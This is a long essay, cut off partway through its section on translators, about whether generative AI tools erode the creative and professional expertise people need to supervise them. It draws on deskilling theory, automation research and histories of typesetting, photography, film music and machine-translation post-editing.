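# Do generative tools strengthen or erode the creative expertise needed to supervise them?

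## What it takes to supervise creative work made by a machine

Generative tools are AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video from a request, usually written. People in design, publishing, music and film who once drafted such work by hand now spend part of their time instructing a tool, choosing among its outputs and fixing them. Researchers disagree about whether people can keep supervising these tools well when they make less work themselves, and whether newcomers who never made much can learn to supervise them at all.

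Suppose an art director needs a poster for a concert season. She describes it to an image generator, which returns forty layouts, and she throws out most of them within a minute. One of the few she keeps has by far the best picture, but a viewer notices the sponsor's logo before the date. She can move the logo herself in a layout program. Or she can ask the tool for a smaller logo and a larger date, then check that nothing else has changed, such as the soloist's left hand.

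The example involves several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. Hands-on skill is the ability to make the poster without the generator. Judgment is the ability to tell better work from worse and to say what is wrong with it. A colleague might feel that the poster was off but be unable to say why. Correction means fixing a fault once someone has noticed it, by hand or by instructing the tool again. Supervision consists of instructing the tool, judging and correcting its work, and answering for the result. This art director learned layout by doing it, but her successor may not have.

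Many workers expected to end up in roughly her position. In July 2023, Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues held workshops with 54 people from seven US industries, including advertising, for *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (2024). Participants largely expected generative AI to do menial work under human review. They also thought it might amplify the deskilling already under way in their industries. These two expectations are in tension, because a review is worth little if the reviewers have lost their skill.

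"Deskilling" can mean a fall in the skill that a job requires or a fall in the skill of the person doing it. An employer can cause the first by rewriting a job description. The second takes longer, and it happens when a skilled person loses the skill by no longer practicing, or when a learner never acquires it because the tool did the work that would have been practice. *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, a study based on interviews with 38 professionals, objects to sorting these changes into "upskilling" and "deskilling". The objection is sound, because the same tool can lower the skill a job requires while the person doing the job gets better at it.

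### Prompting, evaluating and editing

In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici (2025) offer a simple model of a person working with an AI system. The person assesses the task, gives the system an input (for a generative tool, a prompt), evaluates the output, and then accepts it, tries again or edits it. Expertise can matter in prompting, evaluating and editing. If it matters in none of these, a novice with the tool performs about as well as an expert, which Crowston and Bolici call a leveling effect. If it matters a good deal, the tool multiplies the effect of what the expert already knows, and the gap between expert and novice widens.

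From this they conjecture that leveling should occur when prompts are ready-made, anyone can assess the output and little editing is needed, while experts should benefit more when prompts are open-ended, the output is hard to assess and editing is heavy. A café owner who fills in a template and prints the first flyer fits the first case. The art director, who can write any prompt, has forty candidates to assess and needs to move a logo, is close to the second.

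The studies they review fit the model fairly well. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals did a writing task. Those with ChatGPT mostly submitted its text with little or no editing, and the people who had scored worst beforehand improved most. Wang, Gao and Agarwal studied a system that proposes billing codes for medical records. Experienced coders gained more from it because they could rule out wrong suggestions faster. Kim and Kang gave mutual fund analysts a rating algorithm, and the analysts' explanations got worse, especially those by junior analysts, who struggled to work its results into their own reasoning.

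Prompting is the weak part of the model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* treats it as a skill that can determine how much a tool raises productivity, much as spreadsheet modeling did for early personal computers. That may be right, but Crowston and Bolici found no study in which better prompting gave experienced workers an advantage. Where experience helped, the advantage came from evaluating and using the output.

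Few of these studies concern creative work. Also, when Crowston and Bolici interpret leveling as deskilling, they mean that the job now requires less skill. A novice may match an expert when the tool is on, but that doesn't show whether the expert's skill has declined or whether the novice is learning, and Crowston and Bolici leave the question about novices open.

### The divided craft

The fear that a new way of working can erode the skills of a craft is much older than generative AI. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) gave it its best-known form. In one of the book's examples, a tinsmith making a single funnel draws, cuts, rolls and solders in turn. For a large order, he makes a pattern, cuts all the pieces, then rolls them all, and so on. He has divided the work into steps but still controls every one. The decisive change comes when an employer gives each step to a different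 person.

Charles Babbage explained in 1832 why dividing a job among workers saves the employer money. A workman who does the whole job needs enough skill for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy parts. An employer who splits the job pays only for the skill each part requires. By Babbage's figures for pin-making, employing only all-round craftsmen would have more than doubled the labor bill.

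Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", applied the idea to skilled work. He spent 26 years on metal-cutting experiments, reduced the twelve variables of lathe work to a kind of slide rule, and had his machinists follow the resulting instructions instead of their own experience. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, in which managers plan the work and workers carry it out. Before this separation, the same person learned to do the work and to judge it at the same time. Braverman wrote that a craftsman served three to seven years of apprenticeship and had to "become the best judge" of how to apply the trade to a given problem.

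A generative tool seems to reverse Taylor's arrangement, since the machine executes and the art director keeps the conception. But Braverman held that once planning is separated from handwork, employers divide the planning in the same way. A studio could pay one senior person to write the brief and cheaper staff to sort the forty layouts. This has already happened to some extent in television. *Introduction* (Anderson, Ling and Brophy, 2026), the opening essay of a journal issue on the fiftieth anniversary of Braverman's book, describes a study by Zoellner and Dixon of British factual programs. In that study, producer-directors who used to control both conception and execution now liken the work to a sausage factory.

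Braverman's critics replied that skill often shifts or grows. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked the thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, pointed out that the answer varies with the research design. Studies of the whole workforce suggest little net change in skill, while case studies of particular sectors find gains in some and losses in others. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, saw a modest rise in skill. Professional and technical workers grew from 4 percent of the US workforce in 1900 to 16 percent in 2000, while machine operatives and non-farm laborers fell from 26 percent to 12 percent.

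Braverman had anticipated figures like these and objected that they ignore what farmers know from experience and class machine operatives as semi-skilled merely because they work with machines. Adler grants such objections some truth but thinks they cannot reverse so large a shift. He adds that educated workers have continued to earn a wage premium, which is hard to explain if jobs did not need their education. Americans without a college degree have fared worse. VoxEU's *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers* cites work by the economist David Autor showing that nearly all their occupational change from 1970 to 2016 was from the middle toward the bottom.

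The critics have the stronger case about skill levels across the whole economy. But an economy can add skilled jobs while a particular craft declines, and having more accountants does not help a publisher who needs someone to spot a badly drawn hand. Creative work may also be hard to divide up. *Labor and Capital in the Twenty-First Century* faults Braverman for overlooking limits to deskilling such as the difficulty of standardizing services, and most creative commissions are hard to standardize in some way.

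### The operator who must step in

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) worried about what people can still do when a machine fails. She drew on industrial process plants and aircraft flight decks, and argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

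An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may have become a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than running the process normally. Knowledge also depends on use. People recall best what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a plant only by applying it and getting feedback on whether it was right. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the consequence for monitoring, which is that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for and would be useless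 if they had to take over.

Much of the expertise that fades here is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and others learn by working alongside them. Taylor tried to write down what machinists knew, and for cutting speeds he largely succeeded. A sense that a layout is crowded is harder to reduce to rules. To the extent that such judgment is tacit, a firm cannot preserve it in a manual once people stop practicing it.

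The comparison between a control room and a design studio is imperfect. Some plant failures allow operators only seconds to respond, whereas an art director usually has hours. Bainbridge also relied on experiments showing that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, and a person sorting forty flawed layouts has plenty to look at. But plant operators have target values and alarms to help them detect faults, while an art director has to notice a dull poster without them. As the tools improve and obvious faults become rare, the art director's job becomes more like the operator's.

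This is when automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output, matters most. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI systems of differing accuracy. Expert recruiters given the less accurate system read the applications carefully and judged them better than those given the more accurate one, who relied on it. With the more accurate system, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones. So a supervisor can have the skill but not use it, and worse judgments alone don't prove that the skill has been lost.

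### The argument and its rival

Together, these older ideas form an argument with four steps. Generative tools take over the making of creative work, so people practice making it less. Judgment depends on that practice, and nothing else replaces it. If all four steps hold, the number of people fit to supervise the tools shrinks as the tools spread. The decline may go unnoticed for a while because current supervisors learned their trade before the tools spread.

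Others agree that tools take over the making but expect the opposite result. An art director who no longer spends hours cutting figures out of backgrounds can spend that time on what the poster is meant to do. There are precedents outside the arts. Crowston and Bolici describe a paper mill that Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where automation gave production workers control over more than the single functions they had before, and they took on some of their managers' work. Jia and colleagues found that when an AI made the opening calls for credit card sales, the agents kept the part of the job where skill made a difference, and the top agents were 2.8 times as likely as the bottom ones to close a sale.

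Generative tools also make it easier for newcomers to start. In a study by Campero and colleagues, 50 people who were not programmers rebuilt a web page with an AI model's help, and 95 percent of them finished in about the same time as professionals. Similarly, someone who has good visual judgment but draws poorly can now start illustrating without years of drawing lessons. The tools also give people more practice at choosing. A designer who used to compare three or four sketches in a day can now compare forty layouts in an hour. If judgment grows through comparison, this offers more practice than an apprenticeship did.

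How much that practice teaches depends on feedback. Bainbridge's condition was that people use what they know and find out whether it worked. A trainee who picks one layout out of forty learns little unless a client, an audience or a senior colleague reacts to the choice. The opposing case would also fail if employers used the freed hours to produce more work instead of judging it more carefully, or if newcomers could produce work but not see its faults.

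Each step of the worried argument is open to evidence as well:

1. Tools take over making. Records of working time would count against this if they showed creative workers still drafting or rebuilding much of their output by hand.
2. People practice making less. The step fails if cheaper production leads people to take on so many more projects that their hours of hands-on work hold steady, or if learners go on drawing and writing unaided.
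3. Judgment depends on that practice. Lay judges, people without training in the craft, would refute this if they found and explained faults as well as expert judges do. So would trained critics who had never made anything. Makers who still judge well years after they stopped would show only that judgment, once acquired, keeps without practice.
4. Nothing else replaces it. The direct evidence would come from an unassisted test, a measure of what people can do without the AI. If learners who trained by choosing and criticizing did as well on it as learners who trained by making, the step would fall. Bainbridge herself proposed substitutes, a short spell of manual control in every shift or practice on a simulator, and thought the most reliable systems might need the most training of all.

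## How typesetting, photography, recording and sound film moved skill between trades

Forty years ago, the art director with the concert poster could not have moved the sponsor's logo herself. She would have marked the change on a proof and sent it to people in another trade that has since almost disappeared. Machines have taken over the handwork of creative trades several times before, and those cases help show whether people keep their judgment when they no longer do the making themselves. For each case, it helps to know which skill lost its value, who gained, who judged the work afterwards and whether the work got worse. Typesetting is particularly well documented and is the closest case to the art director's own job.

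### What a typesetter knew

Typesetters, also called compositors, put a manuscript into type before a press could print it. Brown's (2022) history of typographical labor, *Out of Sorts*, describes them as making discerning judgments on spacing and hyphenation, and most had also trained as proofreaders. If the word "legends" fell at the end of a line in a narrow newspaper column, a compositor could tighten the spaces between words to fit it in, widen them to push it onto the next line, or break it with a hyphen, though he knew not to break it after "leg". Compositors made such decisions many times on a page, and they learned to make them while setting the type.

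The Linotype, the first successful typesetting machine, was first tested in 1886. It let an operator cast a whole line of metal type from a keyboard instead of picking letters one by one from a case. The operator still decided where each line ended, as hand compositors had. American union newspapers at first called the machine's output poor, but union delegates who watched an improved model in 1891 reported that its spacing was perfect. Thousands of older or more narrowly trained men lost their work. The growth of printing eventually made up for the lost jobs, and the International Typographical Union, which represented the typesetters, won control over who ran the machines.

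Chicago newspapers had to publish without their typesetters during a strike from November 1947 to September 1949. The *Chicago Tribune* had typists produce its columns on special typewriters, pasted the strips onto page layouts and photographed the pages to make printing plates. A biographer of the publisher wrote that the paper soon lost its "haphazard appearance" and sold better than projected. A union historian, writing five weeks into the strike, put the loss of circulation at 12 to 28 percent and blamed it partly on disgust at how the papers looked. Both writers had a side, but anyone can inspect the front page of November 3, 1948, which wrongly announced Dewey's victory over Truman. Almost a year into the strike, its columns still had awkward typewriter spacing, and someone had pasted in five lines upside down.

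The typography got worse, but the *Tribune* kept publishing, and in the first month 47 regional newspapers sent people to watch how it did so. A publisher could accept pages that fell short of the typesetters' standards as long as readers put up with them. The union won most of its demands, but employers had seen that they might one day manage without it.

### From metal to film

The machines that ended the compositor's trade took over the work in stages. In teletypesetting, an operator at a keyboard punched a paper tape that ran a casting machine in the next room or in another town. The operator still decided where each line ended and keyed that in, according to the passages of Cynthia Cockburn's 1983 book *Brothers* collected in Whiki's *Cockburn 1983*. Later the tape drove a phototypesetter, which flashed light through a film negative of the alphabet onto photographic paper. Once computers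 worked out the line endings, the compositor mainly typed and pasted strips of paper onto a page.

Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, found that skill levels in the US printing industry fell between 1931 and 1978. They attributed most of the fall to more capital-intensive methods, which large printers adopted as profit margins shrank after the Second World War. Computerized typesetting was the chief example. The study measured deskilling as a fall in the skill that printing jobs required, and its data end six years before Apple released the Macintosh, so it can't show whether people outside the printing trades were learning what printers had known.

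Cockburn did her research between mid-1979 and late 1981 at four London newspaper firms, where all the compositors were men. They had high wages to lose. London Review of Books' *Stop Press* put average earnings in the newspaper print trade at over £200 a week, with quite a few compositors earning £20,000 to £25,000 a year. *Os homens e a geração de mudanças* (Cockburn, 1998), a Portuguese translation of the book's last chapter, describes a compositor, based on several real men, who had always thought himself superior to the unskilled. During the dispute over the new machines he worked for a while as a milkman and felt degraded. He then returned to a job that others considered less skilled than his old one.

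Some of the skill these men lost was purely manual. A Linotype keyboard had 90 keys in its own layout, and years of practice at typing fast on it helped little on a typewriter layout. Manufacturers could have supplied the old layout on the new machines, and even let each operator choose a keyboard at the start of his shift, but Cockburn reports that most manufacturers and employers thought it important to eliminate the old layout, for political as well as economic reasons. The men also lost control over their equipment. They were used to tinkering with machinery, but nobody dared touch a computer's circuits when it went wrong.

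The men also lost exclusivity. Edinburgh employers had brought women into typesetting during a strike in 1872, and by the end of the century some 750 women were competing with the journeymen there. In 1910, 300 of them petitioned, pointing out that women already competently ran most of the city's Monotype machines, a rival to the Linotype. The employers nonetheless agreed with the men's union to train no new women until mid-1916. Seventy years later, Cockburn thought, the London men faced an unpleasant choice between admitting that typing and pasting had deskilled them and admitting that many women were as skilled as they were. Pay and status are therefore poor measures of how much ability a trade has lost, because some of the pay had come from keeping other people out.

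Employers knew this. A 1977 advertisement for a small phototypesetter, which Brown reproduces, shows a middle-aged craftsman beside a young secretary and promises that she can match him after a couple of hours' instruction. She probably could match his typing, but the advertisement doesn't mention hyphenation. In New York, where the union had let newspapers use computers in exchange for job security, Hochwald found that the old craft jobs had split into clerical "women's work" and professional and technical jobs. In Britain, the print union persuaded some newspapers to accept what London Review of Books calls "double-key stroking", which kept typesetters in the process for a few more years.

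On July 1, 1978, the last night of metal type at the *New York Times*, a documentary crew interviewed a compositor who had spent six years as an apprentice and twenty as a journeyman. He said that all his knowledge was "locked up in a little box now called a computer". Isidore Cyril Cannon, who had also served an apprenticeship in the trade, found it flourishing when he finished a doctorate on London compositors in 1961. When he revisited his old firm many years later, he writes in *The Compositor in London*, less-skilled computer operators had replaced all the compositors.

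The men who ran the printing presses fared better than the compositors. *Masculinity and material culture in technological transitions* describes how many of them retrained from letterpress to offset lithography between the 1960s and the 1980s. The new process was faster and less tiring, and the press operators kept their identity as craftsmen intact, while the compositors did not. The phrase "automation in printing" is too broad to capture this difference between two groups who worked in the same industry in the same decades.

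### Designers take over the type

Before desktop publishing, a graphic designer planned a page that she could not see until the printer had finished it. She sent written directions on spacing, size and weight to a phototypesetting shop, which interpreted them and filled in the details. Other specialists assembled the film negatives. Brown says that the arrangement depended on a mixture of strict direction and trust. Designers were supervising work they could not do themselves, and the process produced a lot of admired design. But the people they supervised were skilled. If a designer's instructions would have left an ugly gap in a headline, a good typesetter could fix it without being asked.

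*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) explains why this division of work between designers and typesetters ended. Every revision used to pass back and forth between them. Once page layout moved to a screen, a designer could try a change and see it at once, so it became more efficient for her to do the typesetting too. Employment of typesetters fell and employment of designers rose. For designers, this was the reverse of what Braverman described, because they now produced the pages they planned and acquired a new hands-on skill.

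WhatTheyThink's *Desktop Publishing's Legacy* counts roughly 70,000 US employees in 1987 in shops that prepared work for the press, including typesetters, platemakers and color separators. About two decades later there were roughly 25,000, most of whom knew little about what those crafts had involved. Over the same period, the number of graphic designers grew from about 56,000 to 163,000, and the number of freelancers among them from about 4,000 to 90,000. Graphic design had no industry code of its own in 1987, so the starting figure is partly guesswork, but that uncertainty is unlikely to explain a near tripling.

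Typesetting is one example of a wider pattern. Bessen found that across US occupations since 1980, computer use was associated with about 1.7 percent faster job growth a year in the occupation using them. Much of this growth came at the expense of other occupations in the same industry, and the net gain was only 0.45 percent. Because these figures count jobs rather than track individual workers, they can't show how many former typesetters became designers.

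In an article drawn from his book *Learning by Doing*, Bessen (2015) reports that the median designer's wage had stagnated for 30 years, while the top tenth earned six-figure salaries or high freelance rates. He blames training. Most design schools still taught for print, the tools kept changing, and employers did not want to pay for training that might soon be obsolete or leave with the employee. The most talented designers taught themselves. This explanation is plausible, but tens of thousands of new freelancers with affordable equipment would also have held down the median, and the wage figures alone can't separate the two effects.

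Desktop publishers worked between the two trades, laying out pages on a computer without necessarily having trained as either typesetters or designers. Brown describes designers in the 1990s worrying that such people would undercut them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* (2002) estimated that there were 34,280 desktop publishers in the United States, while a later Bureau profile gives about 4,600 jobs. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the occupation that had looked like the typesetter's successor seems to have mostly vanished too.

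### Where the knowledge went

Some of what typesetters knew was built into software, which now breaks lines, adds hyphens and spaces letters whenever someone types a document. The rest could survive only if designers learned it. Brown argues that the designer's job came to include tasks once done by printers, but in simpler and more indirect forms. Designers took on these tasks without the apprenticeship, and without the union, which had helped maintain typographic standards, pass them on and sometimes enforce them. The union dissolved in 1986, the year new Macintosh software made high-quality digital type directly printable.

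The best source on this transfer covers a neighboring craft called stripping, in which workers assembled film negatives on a light table, layer by layer, into a complete color page. In the spring of 1995, when computers were taking over this work, Theodore Lewis interviewed 48 people, including workers and managers at six printing firms in the American Midwest. In *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry*, Lewis (1997) concluded that much of the craft knowledge now sat in software. But the firms still found that they needed people who understood printing.

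One veteran complained that you could now take someone off the street and sit them at a computer, and "they can do it but they wouldn't know why". His example was trapping, in which a printer makes neighboring colors overlap slightly so that no white gap appears if the paper shifts a little on the press. A novice can turn on trapping from a menu, but he can't notice that it is missing from a customer's file unless he knows what happens on a press, because the file can look perfect on screen.

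Several interviewees believed that knowledge of printing remained useful on computers. A supervisor said it was easier to teach computers to a printer than printing to someone who knew computers. A production manager seated highly paid veterans beside young computer operators so that each would make up for what the other lacked. In a third firm, younger colleagues kept bringing printing questions to a former stripper who was himself still learning the computer. A man with 25 years at his company thought that anyone who did good work on the light table would do the same on the screen.

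A worker at another firm disagreed, saying that strippers used to need 15 or 20 years of experience, which was "not really needed here" any more. He may have been right about routine jobs. Elsewhere, the remaining light-table workers spent much of their time fixing the computer's errors by hand, partly because this was cheaper than running the job again. They found the work dull. It is an early example of the correction work that generative tools now create, and it relied on people who had learned the trade before the computer arrived.

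It was less clear who would do it after them. Industry advisers told the local technical colleges to drop most of the traditional course, keeping only the parts that had historical interest or taught skills used in both methods. Feedback was also declining. The former stripper who answered his colleagues' questions no longer received printed samples of finished jobs, so he could not see how his decisions had turned out. Lewis called it a puzzle whether knowing how to do a job by hand helps with doing it on screen. Many of the printers he interviewed thought it did, but the interviews did not include a test of people with and without the old training working on the same faulty file.

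*From Gutenberg to Gates* (Parnell, 2006) follows five Edinburgh printing companies through three rounds of study between 1991 and 2006. Maureen Parnell had worked as a compositor in the 1980s, hired without an apprenticeship when computerized typesetting came in. She found that computerized typesetting did bring deskilling, but the skills workers had learned over many years stayed relevant, and they were glad to acquire the new ones. Their main complaint was that customers, who now dealt closely with them, allowed far less time for each job. Both workers and managers had lost some of their capacity to produce work that met their own standards.

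These printers could still see that a job fell short, but they had no time to fix it. Their worse work didn't prove that they had lost skill, and the same was true of the recruiters who relied on an accurate AI system.

Typography got worse in some respects, at least for a while. Makers of metal type had drawn a separate version of a typeface for each size, adjusting it slightly to keep small letters readable and large ones elegant. Phototypesetters often enlarged or shrank a single design with a lens, so these adjustments were lost. But phototypesetting also let letters overlap for the first time, and adventurous designers made good use of this. In *Twentieth Century Book Design Minus Name Dropping*, Russem, who calls his younger self a "letterpress bigot", says he once thought that standards had dropped over the century. He now thinks that they became simpler, and that books became more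 available and more useful.

The people judging had changed too. By the 1990s the designers who controlled the type also decided what counted as good typography, and some of them broke the old rules of legibility on purpose. A compositor might have seen faults in what these designers meant as a statement. None of these studies compared printed pages from before and after well enough to settle the matter. They support only the conclusions that the visible disaster of the strike years did not last, that software took over many of the routine decisions, and that opinion on the rest depends on whose standard one applies.

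### Portraits, theater orchestras and home studios

The other cases are useful mainly because the machine did something different in each. Hertzmann's *Three Types of Art Technologies* separates tools that keep an artist's controls but remove drudgery, such as digital painting, from technologies that distribute existing work, such as recorded music. Photography is a third type, which makes pictures semi-automatically and takes over the low-level decisions about how to render them.

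Before photography, a family that wanted a small portrait hired a painter of miniatures. With photography, the skill of capturing a likeness by hand lost its value. Photographers benefited, as did the many sitters who could never have afforded a painter. Painting continued and changed a great deal, but this did little to help people who made a living from miniatures. Many of them became photographers.

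In a 1931 essay, the German critic Walter Benjamin argued that early portrait photographs were so good because these converts had trained as craftsmen, and that taste declined sharply once businessmen moved into the trade and retouching spread. This is one critic's opinion about a period before he was born, and novelty and long exposures also helped early photographs. But it fits the delayed decline predicted by people who worry that generative tools erode expertise. The people judging the work had also changed, since customers mostly wanted a likeness and cared less than critics did about anything else.

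In the silent-film era, theaters hired pianists, organists or whole orchestras to accompany the picture. Sound film put most of them out of work within a few years of 1927, and estimates of the jobs lost in the United States run to around 20,000. *Stage to Studio*, James Kraft's 1996 history of American musicians and sound technology, describes how work became concentrated in a few cities, where a small number of players earned well in the film studios, radio and recording. Playing well remained as difficult and valuable as before, but one recorded performance could now serve hundreds of theaters that had each needed live musicians every night.

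The musicians' union ran newspaper advertisements against "canned music" and asked the public to insist on live players, but the public did not. Small-town audiences that had been listening to a single pianist now heard a full orchestra, although audiences in the grand city theaters lost a live one. Decisions about what sounded right also moved from the local bandleader, who could watch the audience, to a music director at the studio. Hertzmann points out that recording later made new kinds of music possible, from tape experiments to hip-hop, but this came too late for most of the pit musicians.

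Some of what happened in typesetting also happened in music recording. Cheap software let musicians do at home what had once required a professional studio's engineers and expensive equipment. In *The Software Slump?* (2009), the geographer Andrew Leyshon linked studio closures to this software and to record companies' shrinking recording budgets. Engineers lost steady work, and there was much less demand for their knowledge of microphones, rooms and mixing, or for the studios where junior assistants could learn it by watching.

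In a 2012 study, the economist Joel Waldfogel tried to measure whether music had got worse, using critics' retrospective lists of the best albums and songs, along with data on airplay and sales. Songs normally get less airplay as they age. If one year's songs lose less airplay than others of the same age, listeners presumably find that year's music better. By these measures, he found no decline, and possibly some improvement, in the quality of new music after 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster appeared and recording revenue began to fall.

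This is good evidence against the idea that cheap tools ruin an art, but weaker evidence about engineers' skill. Critics and radio listeners respond to songs, and a great song with a muddy bass may do well on every one of these measures. Cheaper recording also let far more people try, and if enough people try, the best results can improve while the average recording gets worse. Many experienced engineers were also still around to mix and finish records that began in a bedroom.

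### The art and the people who practice it

One could take comfort from this history and conclude that the creative trades always adapt, and that the current worry is the usual one. People said photography would end painting, but there are still painters. The music profession survived sound film, and there are far more graphic designers now than when typesetters had a union.

This is largely right about the arts but often wrong about the people who worked in them. Apart from a lucky few, the theater organists of 1926 were not composing film scores in 1930, and employers filling the growing number of design jobs did not have to hire 55-year-old compositors. Much depended on the employer. Two of Lewis's printing firms were unionized and adopted the same technology. One retrained its strippers in order of seniority because its managers thought it would be "a real tragedy" to leave older workers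 without jobs. The other fired many of its strippers and hired younger people who knew computers.

Retraining was hard even for those who got it. A journeyman stripper at the first company described six months of headaches and sleepless nights, and said he felt helpless when the computer's result was wrong. Others enjoyed the change and found their old work monotonous in comparison. So "adapting" could mean anything from starting a second career they preferred to having no career at all.

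If an art survives but its practitioners leave, newcomers have to acquire the judgment used in supervision through software, by working alongside the practitioners, or by working it out again for themselves. Printing firms passed on this judgment for a time by seating the generations together, and typesetting decisions that fitted into rules were written into programs. The survival of graphic design doesn't guarantee that the rest of the typesetters' tacit knowledge survived, because a trade can flourish for decades without anyone missing what people in an earlier trade knew. Some employers do still miss that knowledge, and the *London Review of Books* continued to rely on typesetters long after the change because its editors mostly work by hand.

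### How generative tools differ

In most of these cases, the machine took over execution while a person still decided what the work should be. The Linotype cast the line, but an editor chose the words and someone planned the page. A layout program can move a logo anywhere, but the designer has to choose where. A photographer picks the moment, the light and the angle, and a home-recording program still needs someone to play. The people who gained from each change made these kinds of decisions all day, so they got plenty of practice.

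A generative tool also takes over much of the composing. When the art director asks for a poster for a concert season, she does not say how large the date should be relative to the soloist. The generator sets that size in each of forty versions, and she chooses among them. An idea for a poster usually leaves most of the poster undecided, and many of the decisions that matter come up during the work, so a person who skips the work does not make them. Companies that sell such tools, and much of the press, nevertheless present this as freeing the idea from the labor of carrying it out. *Generative AI and Creative Work (2025)* found this theme in an analysis of 188 articles from 19 outlets and 19 product descriptions.

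Hertzmann instead groups text-to-image systems with photography, because both automate the low-level decisions and leave the artist mainly with high-level controls. The comparison has some merit. A camera settles thousands of details that a painter would have to think about, and photographers developed their own judgment without learning to paint. If generators turn out to be like cameras, people may become very good at using them in ways that a traditional illustrator would not recognize as skill. But the two still differ considerably, because a photographer has to find or arrange a subject, and a generator supplies that too.

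The closest parallel to supervising a generative tool may be the work of a designer in 1975, who sent written instructions to a typesetting shop and judged what came back. She did this well without ever setting type, but she composed the page herself, and the typesetter knew not to break "legends" after "leg". How well the same arrangement works with a generative tool depends on how many such faults the tool avoids and whether the person instructing it can spot the rest.

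## Translators who correct machine translation

Translators have been correcting machine output for longer than almost any other professional writers, and researchers have counted some of the errors they catch and miss. Most translators first learned to translate entire texts without a machine, unlike designers in 1975, who had never set type.

### The job and the rate

Post-editing means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. The post-editor typically sees the original beside the machine's version and overwrites whatever is wrong. Some clients want only a light edit that makes the text understandable, while others want a full edit that matches the standard of human translation. A careful post-editor has to read both texts, because a Czech subtitle can sound natural and still mistranslate the English dialogue.

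ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing machine translation, requires the same six competences as the standard for translation, including cultural and subject knowledge. It also requires a basic understanding of common machine errors. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, points out that this added requirement is hard to meet because different kinds of system make different errors and change quickly.

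Agencies nevertheless pay much less for post-editing than for translation. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the Czech subtitler Petr Čermoch says a big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing, so he would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts reported that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, says that checking both texts properly is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Such rates favor post-editors who read only the machine's version and fix whatever sounds odd, because they will get through far more pages in a day than Rawson does.

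### Errors that sound right

That shortcut was less risky when machines wrote badly. The older statistical systems, which assembled sentences from phrases in existing translations, left words untranslated and made grammatical mistakes, so errors were often visible without reading the original. In 2016 Google launched a neural system that wrote far more fluently. It made 60 percent fewer errors on average in Google's tests on simple sentences translated from English into French and German, but its fluency could make the remaining errors harder to see.

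Yamada gave 28 Japanese students of English a neural translation to correct, repeating an exercise he had run in 2014 with 43 similar students and Google's statistical system. Both groups worked on a Japanese version of the same 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. The students corrected 77.7 percent of the 31 major errors in the statistical version, but only 68 percent of the 10 in the neural version. The final text was still better with the neural system, with an average of 3.2 major errors remaining instead of 6.9.

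The difference may be due to chance. The two groups had different students, the text was short, and in the paper's conclusion Yamada treats the gap in correction rates as not significant. Individual students' correction rates in the neural group ranged from 40 to 90 percent, a much wider spread than the gap between the two groups.

Two of the sentences show how the students went wrong. In the English text, Apple's Gil Amelio "turned to" NeXT Computer for an operating system in 1996. The machine translated this as Amelio moving to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese was natural, and the move was believable for an executive. This sentence accounted for 38 percent of all the errors left in the students' final texts, and they edited it less than the average sentence, so most of them probably never noticed the problem. In the terms used for the art director, this was a failure of judgment.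 Another sentence credited Jobs as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, which the machine translated as having "become a member". The students edited that sentence more than average, but some of them changed it to say that he had invested money. They seem to have realized that something was wrong without knowing what was right, which was a failure of correction.

When the students translated from scratch, their most common error was distorted meaning, at 42 percent of the total, as it was for the neural system. The statistical system also made many mistakes that a student would never make and could easily spot. Checkers are most useful when their weaknesses differ from the machine's, and those differences are shrinking as machines write more like people.

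Twenty of the 28 students found post-editing easier than translating, and on average they rated the effort about a fifth lower. Rawson's estimate is very different, but he was describing thorough checking, which takes more effort than post-editing that misses problems such as Amelio.

Yamada's 2014 study also compared the students' post-editing with their grades in a conventional translation course. Those with poor grades were poor post-editors, but some with good grades also post-edited poorly. This suggests that a post-editor needs to be able to translate, but that this ability isn't enough by itself.

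### Students and professionals

Studies that compare professional translators with students have mostly measured something other than how many errors each group catches, though one would expect professionals to catch more. *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT* (Schaeffer, 2022) tracked the eyes and keystrokes of 30 staff translators at the European Commission and 30 translation students. Each participant saw 81 sentences from the Commission's own neural system, each with one error or none, and had no time limit.

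Participants' first look at a word lasted longer when the word was wrong, and this difference didn't depend on their competence. But after a short first look at an error, the more competent translators corrected it quickly, and after a long one, they deliberated before typing. The less competent translators did the reverse. Experience seems to have helped people decide how far to trust a first impression. However, Schaeffer analyzed only the errors that participants corrected, so the results can't show whether students missed more errors.

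Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) compared 25 professionals with 27 students who post-edited from English into Spanish, and found no significant difference in time or in how long their eyes rested on the text. These results measure effort, and two people who spend the same time on a page can leave very different numbers of errors in it.

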